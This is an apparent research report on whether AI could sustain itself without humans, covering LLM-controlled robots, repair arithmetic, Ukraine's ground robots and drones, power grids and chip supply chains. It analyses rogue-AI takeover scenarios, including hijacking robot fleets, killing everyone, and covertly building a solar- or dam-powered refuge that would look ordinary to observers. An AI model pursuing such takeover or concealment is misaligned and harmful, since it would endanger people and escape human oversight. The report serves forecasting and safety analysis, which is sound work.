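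Opus 5.5 took an average of 280 seconds per successful trial, and the arm spent three quarters of that time waiting for the model's output. The specialized models took about a minute or less when they succeeded. An AI can avoid this delay by writing a program that then runs without the AI, as in *ACE-CaP-0*. Across eight tasks, including the charger task, such programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials and took between 1 and 2.3 minutes on average. While the AI was developing the programs, people showed the robot what to do at the AI's request and could put the objects back in place up to ten times per task.

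Opus 5.5 did very well in Apple's laboratory and badly in the homes and food courts where Nguyen and colleagues tested it. The tasks and surroundings were very different, but so was the software connecting the model to the robot, which can greatly affect performance. Bagherieh and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 83% of the full set of simulated tasks with their setup, but on only 25% of a subset with another group's. Some of the failures in unfamiliar places may therefore come from poor connecting software, which a capable AI could improve without changing any hardware.

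Isola (2026) writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that AI spreads slowly through robotics because a specialized model needs training for each type of robot. If a general-purpose model in a data center could run any robot with an internet connection, a software update could give AI to a machine that has none today. Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the remaining problems of delay and reliability can probably be solved. With such a model, whoever seized a mixed fleet in RAND's hijacking scenario would no longer need a separate model for each machine.

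### Is it the hands or the brain?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks hands are the main obstacle. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which people rely on constantly to handle objects. Companies train humanoids mostly on video and teleoperation, which record very little about touch. On this view, more of the same data won't produce a dexterous robot, because it lacks the most important information.

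In Leet and colleagues' experiment, for example, the robot had to lift a thin-walled bowl by pinching its edge. A person would have felt the bowl between their fingers, but the gripper's reading was the same whether it had caught the bowl or closed on nothing. Weaker models often let go of a bowl they were holding securely. Stronger models checked by trying to lift it, which worked but used up a move.

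The opposite view is that better control would get much more out of existing hardware. Surgeons have operated for years through robots that gave them little or no sense of touch, so a simple gripper can do a lot with skilled control. The clearest evidence comes from simulated tests by Bagherieh and colleagues, where changing only the model, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, raised success from 35% to 83% with the same two-fingered gripper.

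About half of the tasks that Opus 5.5 still failed involved objects that were the wrong shape or weight for a standard grasp. So the AI model controlling the robot seems to have been the main bottleneck until recently, and hands become more important as the models improve. This would make robots' clumsiness a less reliable safeguard for humanity, because models improve faster than hardware. But the tasks were mostly picking up, pouring and stacking. Threading a cable through a machine or freeing a rusted bolt requires a much more capable hand, and maintaining a power station involves a lot of both.

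### Factories, warehouses and breakdowns

Companies' own reports from factories and warehouses describe much longer runs, on much narrower jobs. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. That is about 125 ten-hour shifts. Agility Robotics said the same month that Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins at a warehouse in Georgia. In both cases the robot repeated one kind of task in a place people had arranged for it. Figure also listed zero human interventions per shift, but as a target rather than a record of how often people stepped in.

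Figure named the robot's forearm as the part that failed most often. Breakdowns matter more for a self-sufficient AI than for a car company, because the AI's robots would have to repair each other. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and each repair takes five hours of labor. Keeping 1,000 robots working would take about 50 human repairers at any moment. If robots did the repairs and took ten times as long, the 1,000 robots would need 500 repair robots. The repair robots would also break down and need repairs, which brings the total to 1,000 repair robots, or one for every working robot.

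If r is a robot's repair time divided by its working time between breakdowns, keeping N worker robots running takes R = rN / (1 − r) repair robots. With an illustrative r of 0.5, there must be as many repair robots as workers. If r reaches 1, the robots can't keep up however many there are. Halving the breakdown rate helps exactly as much as halving the repair time. Makers of ordinary factory arms advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, which would make r tiny even with very slow robot mechanics. Humanoid makers rarely publish a comparable figure.

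Even the experiments described above depended on people to look after the machines. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators to run trials, reset objects and judge the results for a fleet of more than 100 robots. In Leet and colleagues' tests, the highest-scoring model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, took so long to choose each move that an arm sometimes overheated from holding itself up, and the trial had to end early. An AI could learn to rest the arm on the table between moves. Replacing a burned-out motor would be much harder, and none of these experiments tested repair.

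### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are by far the most tested robots that move among the public. Waymo, the largest American operator, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. A machine can be safer than people on average and still mishandle an unusual situation that most people would understand at once.

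After more than two decades of development, this fleet no longer needs drivers, but it still depends on people. Waymo's staff give guidance when a car's software can't determine what to do, and other workers charge, clean and repair the cars. A self-sufficient AI would have to do all of this work without people.

### Why software is moving faster

METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

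Some robot scores are rising even faster. Leet and colleagues found that the best score on their six jobs doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. But scores can't exceed 100%, so a score of 48% can double only once more, and getting from there to near-perfect reliability may take much longer. METR's measure has no such ceiling, but robots don't have an equivalent yet, such as the longest physical job a robot can do in an unfamiliar place without help.

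If results from simulation hold on real machines, what one robot learns could be copied to others as quickly and easily as software. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practice RoboDojo's simulated tasks and keep notes and code about what worked. Its success rate on new arrangements of the same tasks rose from 26% to 84%, although the researchers kept the best of five practice runs for each task. The notes also helped weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 20% of the time after its own practice and 43% of the time with Opus 5.5's notes.

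Somebody or something still has to run the practice and judge the results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that software usually comes with tests that an AI can easily run after every change, while a physical test uses up robot time. Automated judging is also unreliable. The paper cites a study in which the best of 13 automated judges had a balanced accuracy of 77% at telling whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 50%. A robot doing a two-minute task can make 30 attempts an hour, so an AI with 1,000 robots could make 30,000. It would also need something to put the objects back after each attempt, and in most of today's experiments a person does this.

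## What does the war in Ukraine show about running robots and drones at scale?

The war in Ukraine is the largest body of evidence on how unmanned machines perform under attack. Drones can now hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometers of the front, an area soldiers call the kill zone. Trucks seldom get through it, so Ukraine increasingly sends unmanned ground vehicles on the last part of the journey. These robots do some of the most dangerous work of the war, but they depend on many people farther back to steer, repair and replace them.

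### What the mission counts include

Ukraine recorded 7,511 uncrewed ground vehicle missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) shows that the number rose every month from January to August.

The October total covers only missions that delivered supplies or evacuated people, according to UA.NEWS's *Defense Forces' ground units carried out more than 30,000 missions*. Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battle-management software, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defense-technology hub, check the entries. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on new equipment. The count therefore leaves out combat, mine-laying and failed runs.

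Part of the growth may come from better record-keeping. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, reports that small groups of soldiers often ran robots unofficially in 2025. The points gave them a reason to report their missions. The number of units using ground robots also rose, from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026), a study for the defense website War on the Rocks. Recorded missions per unit went from about 64 to about 61 over the same months, so the early growth in missions came from more units taking part.

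A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms per mission. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026), one army corps ran more than 18,000 missions in a year, moving about 4,500 tons of cargo and more than 600 wounded soldiers. That averages a quarter of a ton per mission and roughly one casualty for every 30 missions. At the same average load, October's missions would have moved nearly 8,000 tons, which 400 large trucks could carry in one trip each if they could get through. Viktor Pavlov, who founded a school for robot operators, said in LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) that ground robots met only about 10% of the army's need for supply and evacuation runs.

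### How much fighting the robots do

Figures for how much Ukraine uses ground robots (UGVs) in combat vary, but all are low. An army officer cited by KSE Institute said 12% of UGV missions were combat, 47% were logistics and evacuation, and about a quarter were engineering work such as laying and clearing mines. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, Bidochko found that about 95% of tasks were logistics or evacuation and only 2% were combat. Tencore, a Ukrainian company that has delivered more than 4,000 UGVs, said in July 2026 that "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

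The few combat missions by ground robots get most of the attention. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky reported that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without any infantry, the first case of its kind, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026). In a similar operation in the summer of 2025, Ukrainian infantry waited about five kilometers away and moved in after the Russians surrendered. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the April capture a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. People still steer most ground robots from a distance, and robots on wheels or tracks can't cross much of the terrain that a soldier can by climbing, jumping or wading.

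Ukrainian officers also say that one UGV with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days in 2025. The Insider reports that its operators sent it out every morning and brought it back every evening, while *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Drones watched the area continuously and passed targets to a remote operator, according to *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The same article quotes an army spokesperson saying there is "never enough" battery life or ammunition. The episode shows that one machine can do a job that would have put several soldiers in danger, as long as people can reach it every day or two.

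### Jamming, mud and mines

A remotely operated robot needs a working link to its operator, and each kind of link has a weakness. Jamming and hills can interrupt radio. Jamming can't affect a fiber-optic cable, but an explosion can cut it, and its length limits the robot's range. Starlink, a satellite internet service, works at any distance, but it often provides only about 10 megabits per second, which makes for poor video, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Since mid-2026, Russia has also been jamming the satellite frequencies that Ukraine's terminals use.

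Russian units lost most of their Starlink access in February 2026, when a block on unregistered terminals took effect. Most went back to radio, and The Insider reports that their robots regularly lost the signal on low ground. Some operators had to stay close to their machines, which defeats much of the purpose of using a robot. A Russian drone developer acknowledged that Russia was using fewer ground robots while Ukraine was using more.

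This may be the closest real example of weakening a robot force by cutting off its communications. The effect was limited, because Russia turned to relays, cables and escort drones. In the autumn it was still using enough ground robots for Ukrainian crews to hit hundreds of them a month.

Rough ground is nearly as big a problem as jamming. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to bring back a wounded soldier, traveling about 12 kilometers each way. Its average speed was 2 kilometers an hour. Robots that do well on test ranges often encounter their hardest terrain for the first time in combat. They get stuck in craters, hit mines, and stand out on thermal cameras in cold weather. One Ukrainian officer, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

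### How much drones do by themselves

KSE Institute estimates that Ukraine's industry produced $6.3 billion worth of aerial drones in 2025, about 25 times the value of the ground robots it produced. Drones accounted for 80 to 85% of strikes on targets near the front that year. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, carried out roughly 30,000 to 45,000 strikes a month.

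Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, one branch of its military, claimed that the number of Russian soldiers it killed or wounded rose from about 13,500 in September 2026 to just over 20,000 in November, according to UA.NEWS's *W listopadzie siły bezzałogowe zlikwidowały ponad 20 tysięcy rosyjskich żołnierzy* (2026). These are one side's claims about its enemy's losses, although the branch says it verified them in Delta.

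Counts of strikes don't show how many drones missed, crashed or lost their signal, so they can't give a hit rate. The share that fails can be high. KSE Institute reports that in 2023 Ukraine lost up to half of its drones to its own side, largely because its jammers also blocked the drones' signals.

One response to jamming is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone close enough to see the target and locks onto it, and the drone can then continue even if the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software can recognize a target from about 1 kilometer away in combat, up from 300 meters. A person would therefore still have to steer the first 9 kilometers of a 10-kilometer flight.

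KSE Institute reports that as of early 2026, fewer than 1% of the systems in real combat were truly autonomous. The estimate comes from Ark Robotics, which develops autonomous robots and so has a commercial interest in the shortage, but it fits the other evidence. Most machines that their makers call autonomous follow a preset route or avoid simple obstacles, and a person makes the important decisions.

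### The people behind the robots

Using robots has moved soldiers out of the line of fire, so the operator survives when a drone destroys the robot, but it hasn't made the army smaller. KSE Institute finds that the number of military personnel isn't falling, because people who used to carry supplies now operate machines from cover. RAND likewise concludes that remote operation doesn't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs.

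Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. A supply route may now run 15 to 20 kilometers through the kill zone, and robots typically travel at no more than 15 kilometers an hour, so one mission can require an operator's uninterrupted attention for hours. The reconnaissance drones that monitor the robots while they drive also need pilots.

The robots also need a lot of repair. Driving and firing shake bolts loose and damage electronics, so a technician has to inspect the machine after every run. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian brigades have engineering workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions, and these can often fix a robot within hours. The workshops also make replacement parts, and they change software and radio frequencies when Russian jamming changes. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan used to send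 broken robots back to factories in Massachusetts, which would be too slow for this war.

Pavlov says he needs radio technicians, electrical and electronics engineers, network engineers, mechanics, fitters and welders, but there aren't enough of them. Andriy Kushnerov, an officer in another unit, told LB.ua that only about 10 of roughly 100 brigades make the best use of their robots. He said that if a brigade's new robot company has even 10% of its people, "that's a victory".

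Standard parts would make the work easier. Bidochko writes that common standards have allowed more than 200 manufacturers to supply what increasingly works as a single fleet. But soldiers interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) estimated that about 200 models were in use, and one said that units have to modify practically every robot before they can use it. Many robots arrive without a Starlink terminal or a night-vision camera. The 93rd Brigade designed its own control board for all its machines and tries to stick to 10 models or fewer. But a unit that relies on only one or two suppliers could be left with nothing if a missile hits the factory or parts don't arrive from China.

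### How quickly the fleet wears out

Neither side publishes complete loss figures. The Insider reported that two websites that count equipment in published photos and videos had found 207 lost Ukrainian ground robots and 71 Russian ones by April 1, 2026. Those totals are certainly too low. Kushnerov told LB.ua that a brigade is doing well if it loses only 30 robots a month while keeping its troops supplied. Tencore's chief executive said that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

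Ukraine's defense ministry says that its drone crews destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January 1 and November 23, 2026, and that specialists checked each hit on video (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). The ministry may be counting damaged robots that the General Staff leaves out, but the gap shows that even official figures are uncertain.

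The number of replacement robots Ukraine needs depends on how many missions each one completes before it is lost. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that a typical supply robot costs $15,800 to $18,400 and lasts seven to eight trips before it is hit or breaks down, which is roughly $2,000 to $2,600 per trip. The website *Ground Robots* gives the same lifetime, but neither source explains how it was measured. If the chance of loss is the same on every trip, an average life of 7.5 trips implies a 13% chance of loss per trip, and only about a third of robots would survive eight trips.

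The table applies three reported lifetimes to October's 31,398 missions.

| Missions per robot | Where the figure comes from | Robots used up per month | Per year at October's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Average for one supply robot model near Pokrovsk (The Insider) | about 15,700 | about 188,000 |
| 7.5 | Typical supply robot (Robot Today) | about 4,200 | about 50,000 |
| 18 | One robot's runs in a single month (Lowy Institute) | about 1,700 | about 21,000 |

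The figure in the middle row is close to Ukraine's target of supplying more than 50,000 ground robots in 2026. If it is right, meeting the target would only replace losses at October's pace, without enlarging the fleet. At about $17,000 each, 50,000 robots would cost around $850 million, more than three times the value of all the ground robots Ukraine made in 2025.

The first row is too pessimistic for the army as a whole. Robots completed about 111,000 recorded missions from January to August. At two missions per robot, that would have used up more than 55,000 machines. Ukraine delivered about 15,000 in 2025 and had signed contracts for just over 22,000 more by August 2026, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). Volunteers donate some robots and brigades build others, but probably not enough to make up the difference. The third row is probably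 too optimistic, because it describes one robot that a soldier thought worth mentioning.

As another rough check, if 100 brigades each lost 30 robots a month, the army would lose 3,000, a little below the middle estimate. Actual losses could be higher because the ministry's count leaves out failed runs, which also destroy robots. The 50,000 target was also in doubt by May, partly because a tax exemption had expired, which delayed contracts. Zelensky signed a law restoring the exemption at the end of that month.

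### What carries over to a rogue AI

Attrition like this matters less to an army that would otherwise lose soldiers. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach one wounded man who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him out alive. A rogue AI wouldn't have soldiers to save, but it could still treat its robots as expendable if it had a steady supply of new ones. In Ukraine that supply comes from more than 200 companies full of human workers. (How quickly robots could take over such factories is the subject of a later section.)

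The war shows that machines can replace people in very exposed jobs. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries, and the 3rd Assault Brigade says robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations. The often-repeated claim that ground robots have cut casualties by up to 30% is weaker evidence, because Bidochko traces it to a 2024 military model of what systematic use could achieve.

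An AI's robots might have an easier time than Ukraine's at first. Ukrainian robots cross ground that a large army watches day and night, whereas an AI that attacked without warning would meet mostly unprepared people. That advantage would shrink once people organized. Slow ground robots are easy targets for cheap drones, which defenders could use against an AI's machines unless the AI had disabled or taken over the drones.

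These limits may well not last, because much of the human work behind Ukraine's robots exists only because current robots can't drive themselves. An AI that could steer thousands of machines at once, as in the hijacking scenarios, wouldn't need drivers or drone pilots. KSE Institute's development priorities include automatic switching between communication links, navigation without GPS, and automated loading and unloading. Software that let a robot finish its trip after losing its signal would also make jamming less useful. However, RAND notes that putting enough computing power on board makes a robot much more expensive and complicated.

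A rough calculation suggests that replacing every driver and drone pilot would remove fewer than half of the drivers, pilots and workshop staff in the rear. The robot in the last row of the table drove for 88.5 hours over its 18 missions, or about five hours per mission. If that was typical, October's missions took around 155,000 hours of steering, the work of nearly 800 people at 200 hours a month. A second person to fly the drone overhead would bring the total to about 1,500. If each of the 230 units had a workshop of 10 to 12 people, the workshops would employ about 2,500 more.

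Many units don't have a full workshop, and the existing workshops also repair aerial drones, so the real share of repair work could be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the people who load the robots, train the crews and make the parts. An AI could take over some of the workshop's tasks, such as changing software when the enemy starts jamming a new frequency, but it would have more trouble replacing the welders.

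Robots have started to help recover damaged machines. The 93rd Brigade uses ground robots to tow broken robots off the battlefield and pick up crashed drones, which its technicians repair or strip for parts. Vadym Poritskyi, a Ukrainian robot developer quoted by Robot Today, expects that within two to three years only robots will hold the first line, with humans behind it "maintaining, repairing, replacing".

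## How many people does AI need to keep running?

Ukraine's robots depend on people to repair and replace them, and the AI models that might one day steer such robots depend on people too. The models run on chips that need electricity and cooling, power plants need fuel, and someone has to make new chips when the old ones wear out. If everyone who does this work died tonight, most data centers would probably lose power within days, but many of their chips would still be usable years later.

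### Chips that fail every few hours

Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for 54 days. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and hardware failures caused 78% of the interruptions.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in another Meta job, which used about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, a common number, that is about nine interruptions a day. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. New software that let most of the cluster keep working during a failure raised this to 80%.

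Software handles most of these failures by removing the faulty server from the job and restarting without it. The hardest cases were arithmetic errors, which a chip can make without reporting a fault. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. An AI could probably do these investigations, but a person still has to fix the server.

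The share of failures solved by restarting on the same hardware varies a lot. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, which left many of the repairs to the manufacturer.

If all of those failures were permanent, half of the machines would be gone after about 14 months at the higher rate and almost three years at the lower one. The actual losses would be slower, because a reset would revive some machines and a robot could move good parts from one broken server to another. The failure rates also overstate the disruption to a model that is already trained. Training needs thousands of chips to work in step, but each copy of a finished model needs only one server or a small group, so the other copies keep running when a server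 fails.

People also maintain the cooling. Cooling problems caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, but technicians were maintaining the cooling at the time. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that by 2027 one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Without cooling, a hypothetical two-ton rack drawing 100 kilowatts would warm by about 6°C a minute, assuming that each kilogram takes about 500 joules to warm by 1°C. Its chips would switch themselves off within minutes.

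### How long the lights would stay on

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal level (60 hertz in North America). This happened in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power plants while people were turning up their heating. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) explains that the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz before grid operators had cut off enough customers to bring demand back down to supply.

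Power plants disconnect themselves when the grid becomes unstable, so one failure can cause others. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, nine American and eleven Canadian nuclear plants disconnected in the blackout of August 2003. In Sweden the next month, a nuclear plant shut down, and five minutes later a grid failure shut down two units at another. The first plant and those two units had together supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

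*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a power engineer's answer to a reader's question, estimates how long the electricity supply would last with nobody running it. The engineer, Una, has spent many months in power plant control rooms. Operators at a coal plant have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, so many coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for up to a week and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks, but the grid that connects them would collapse sooner. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, and that only a few sites would still have power after a week.

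This is one engineer's old guess. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote, but it now supplies less than a fifth. A newer estimate might give a different number of hours, but it seems unlikely to reach months for the grid as a whole. Data centers have backup batteries and diesel generators, typically with enough fuel for a day or two.

Una's estimates are much longer if the operators have warning. They could split the grid into islands, cut off nonessential customers and ignore minor alarms. Nuclear plants could then run for a year or more before refueling, and the 45 to 60 days of coal at a typical plant might last six months at reduced output. An AI that had planned the attack could prepare in advance, but it would need to control the plants and have robots or people on site.

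Much of the fuel travels a long way. In 2026, the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest levels since the 2022–23 energy crisis. This happened even though people were still available to find other suppliers and reroute ships.

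### What slows new data centers

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's 28,600. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that this would roughly double to 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency tracked 93 data centers built specially for AI, with a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts.

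Shortages of power and hardware hold the industry back more than money does. Planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), memory chips and power equipment are all scarce. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks, with delays of years.

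Developers in the United States are building gas power plants next to their data centers to avoid relying on the grid. To supply a data center reliably, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and the turbines are in high demand. A rogue AI trying to build its own power supply would have to compete for the same turbines, unless it could make them itself.

### Making the next chip

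A data center with power and no new chips would run down slowly, over the five to seven years that its GPUs last.

Making chips takes many people and companies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports, citing the OECD, that production can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are major suppliers of the silicon wafers that chips are made from. Japanese companies are also important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. Three companies supply much of the high-purity gas.

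The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. If each supplier had just 50 people working on ASML's orders, a figure made up for illustration, about 300,000 people would work on ASML's machines. Many of them design future machines, and an AI trying only to keep existing factories running could do without those people. But ASML also sends engineers to maintain the machines in its customers' factories, and production would soon suffer without them.

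Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding the squares. A market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000, and one with a single supplier scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated this score for each layer of the AI industry. Use of the leading AI models scored about 1,150, and cloud computing scored 1,410. Fast memory, which three companies make, scored 4,174, advanced packaging scored 8,100, and the machines for making the finest circuits scored 10,000.

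Raw material production is concentrated by country. One country produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some chips, which gives a concentration score of about 9,800. Akimitsu points out that geology doesn't explain this. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminum ores, and the silicon in chips comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. The hard part is refining, so a machine civilization would need refineries more than rare deposits.

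Because production at each of these steps is concentrated in a few sites, losing a single factory could stop everything downstream of it, and no other supplier could step in. But an AI would have to automate or seize only a few sites at each step, although each site has its own long list of suppliers.

The table puts the links in rough order of how soon people's absence would show.

| Link | What people do there | How soon their absence would show |
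|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Balance supply and demand, respond to alarms | Within a day in most of North America (Una) |
| Fuel | Run pipelines, mines and ships; refuel reactors | 1–3 days for gas; up to six months for coal and a year or more for nuclear if operators prepare (Una) |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps and pipes | Minutes after a breakdown that nobody fixes |
| Servers | Replace failed parts | Half of them gone in one to three years (calculated from *ReviveMoE*) |
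| Chip factories | Run and repair the machines | As existing chips reach five to seven years (AI Impacts) |
| Mines and refineries | Extract and purify materials | Once the chip factories run through their stocks |

### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself. Even excellent robots wouldn't be enough, it says, because most people have good hands and still couldn't run a chip factory. An AI could try to keep the experts alive and learn from them, but they are spread over many countries and companies, so winning them all over would be much harder than winning over a group it chose.

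Critics reply that an AI would need only one working site to survive, not the whole grid or chip industry. In a sunny place, about 230 square meters of solar panels, less than the area of a tennis court, could power the 10-kilowatt server that one of the strongest models needs, with a couple of large electric-car batteries for the night. Cooling and cloudy weeks would increase these requirements. The AI could also scavenge from the millions of unused chips in warehouses and delivery trucks. Unused chips may last for decades.

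Survival on this scale would still be precarious. Robots would have to wire up the panels, clean them and replace dead parts, and the robots would break down too. Growing again would be much harder, because the surviving systems would eventually have to restart chip production, which takes 1,000 process steps and is far beyond a few robots scavenging car batteries. Nobody knows how long this would take, and serious estimates range from months to centuries.

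AI Impacts' argument is very strong against an AI that attacked now, without preparation, but weaker against one that had spent a few years setting up a data center beside a dam, with a warehouse of spare parts and a few hundred capable robots. People would probably notice an AI practicing chipmaking, but a solar farm, a stock of spare servers and some warehouse robots would look ordinary because technology companies already buy all of these things.

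*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI systems mathematically as two interdependent populations. In one case, AI systems need human help to recover from shocks. If AI activity makes the human population shrink, fewer people are left to do repairs, so each shock leaves fewer AI systems. That eases the pressure on humans, whose numbers never fall to zero. In the other case, AI systems can restore themselves, and if they grow fast enough compared with humans, their numbers increase without limit. The protection in the first case is gradual, so it wouldn't help people against a single sudden attack by an AI that hadn't thought through the consequences, which AI Impacts calls murder-suicide.

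### What self-sufficiency would take

Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting milestone in January 2026. She was tired of arguments about whether AGI had already arrived and wanted a more concrete milestone. Her test is whether AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

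To keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they run on. With today's technology, that would take large numbers of robots to look after power lines and buildings. The systems would also have to multiply, which they could do at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, print circuits on them, and build new data centers and power plants. Over the long run they would need new raw materials as the old ones ran out, ways to cope with their pollution, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

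The test depends on what people have actually built. An AI might be able to run a power plant with robots, but if people still do that work on the day they all die, the AI may not have enough robots in the right places. Cotra counts this as an advantage of her definition, since it measures the real situation. But once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to hand the work over to it, and she would be surprised if regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks delayed them by more than a couple of years.

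Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She also warns against assuming that people are safe until then, because AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did the physical work for them. Precautions therefore have to come much earlier.

### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars for years, thinks AI is very unlikely to become self-sufficient within ten years and gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there's a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026).

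Lee's starting point is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on sidewalks. He visited in about 2020 and wrote that these robots seemed on the verge of being everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though the job needed no great breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human labor and thin profits are to blame. For humanoid robots, he would expect a further 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and the hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines that would replace people. (How quickly robots could build more robots is a separate question, which comes next.)

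Lee and Cotra disagree about why today's humanoids aren't useful. Lee blames the bodies, particularly the hands, which can't match the human hand's sense of touch. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is the brains, as it was with self-driving cars. The robot experiments described earlier mostly support her, because a better model greatly improved results with the same simple gripper. Lee partly agrees, since he thinks very cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people fitted existing machines with bigger knobs.

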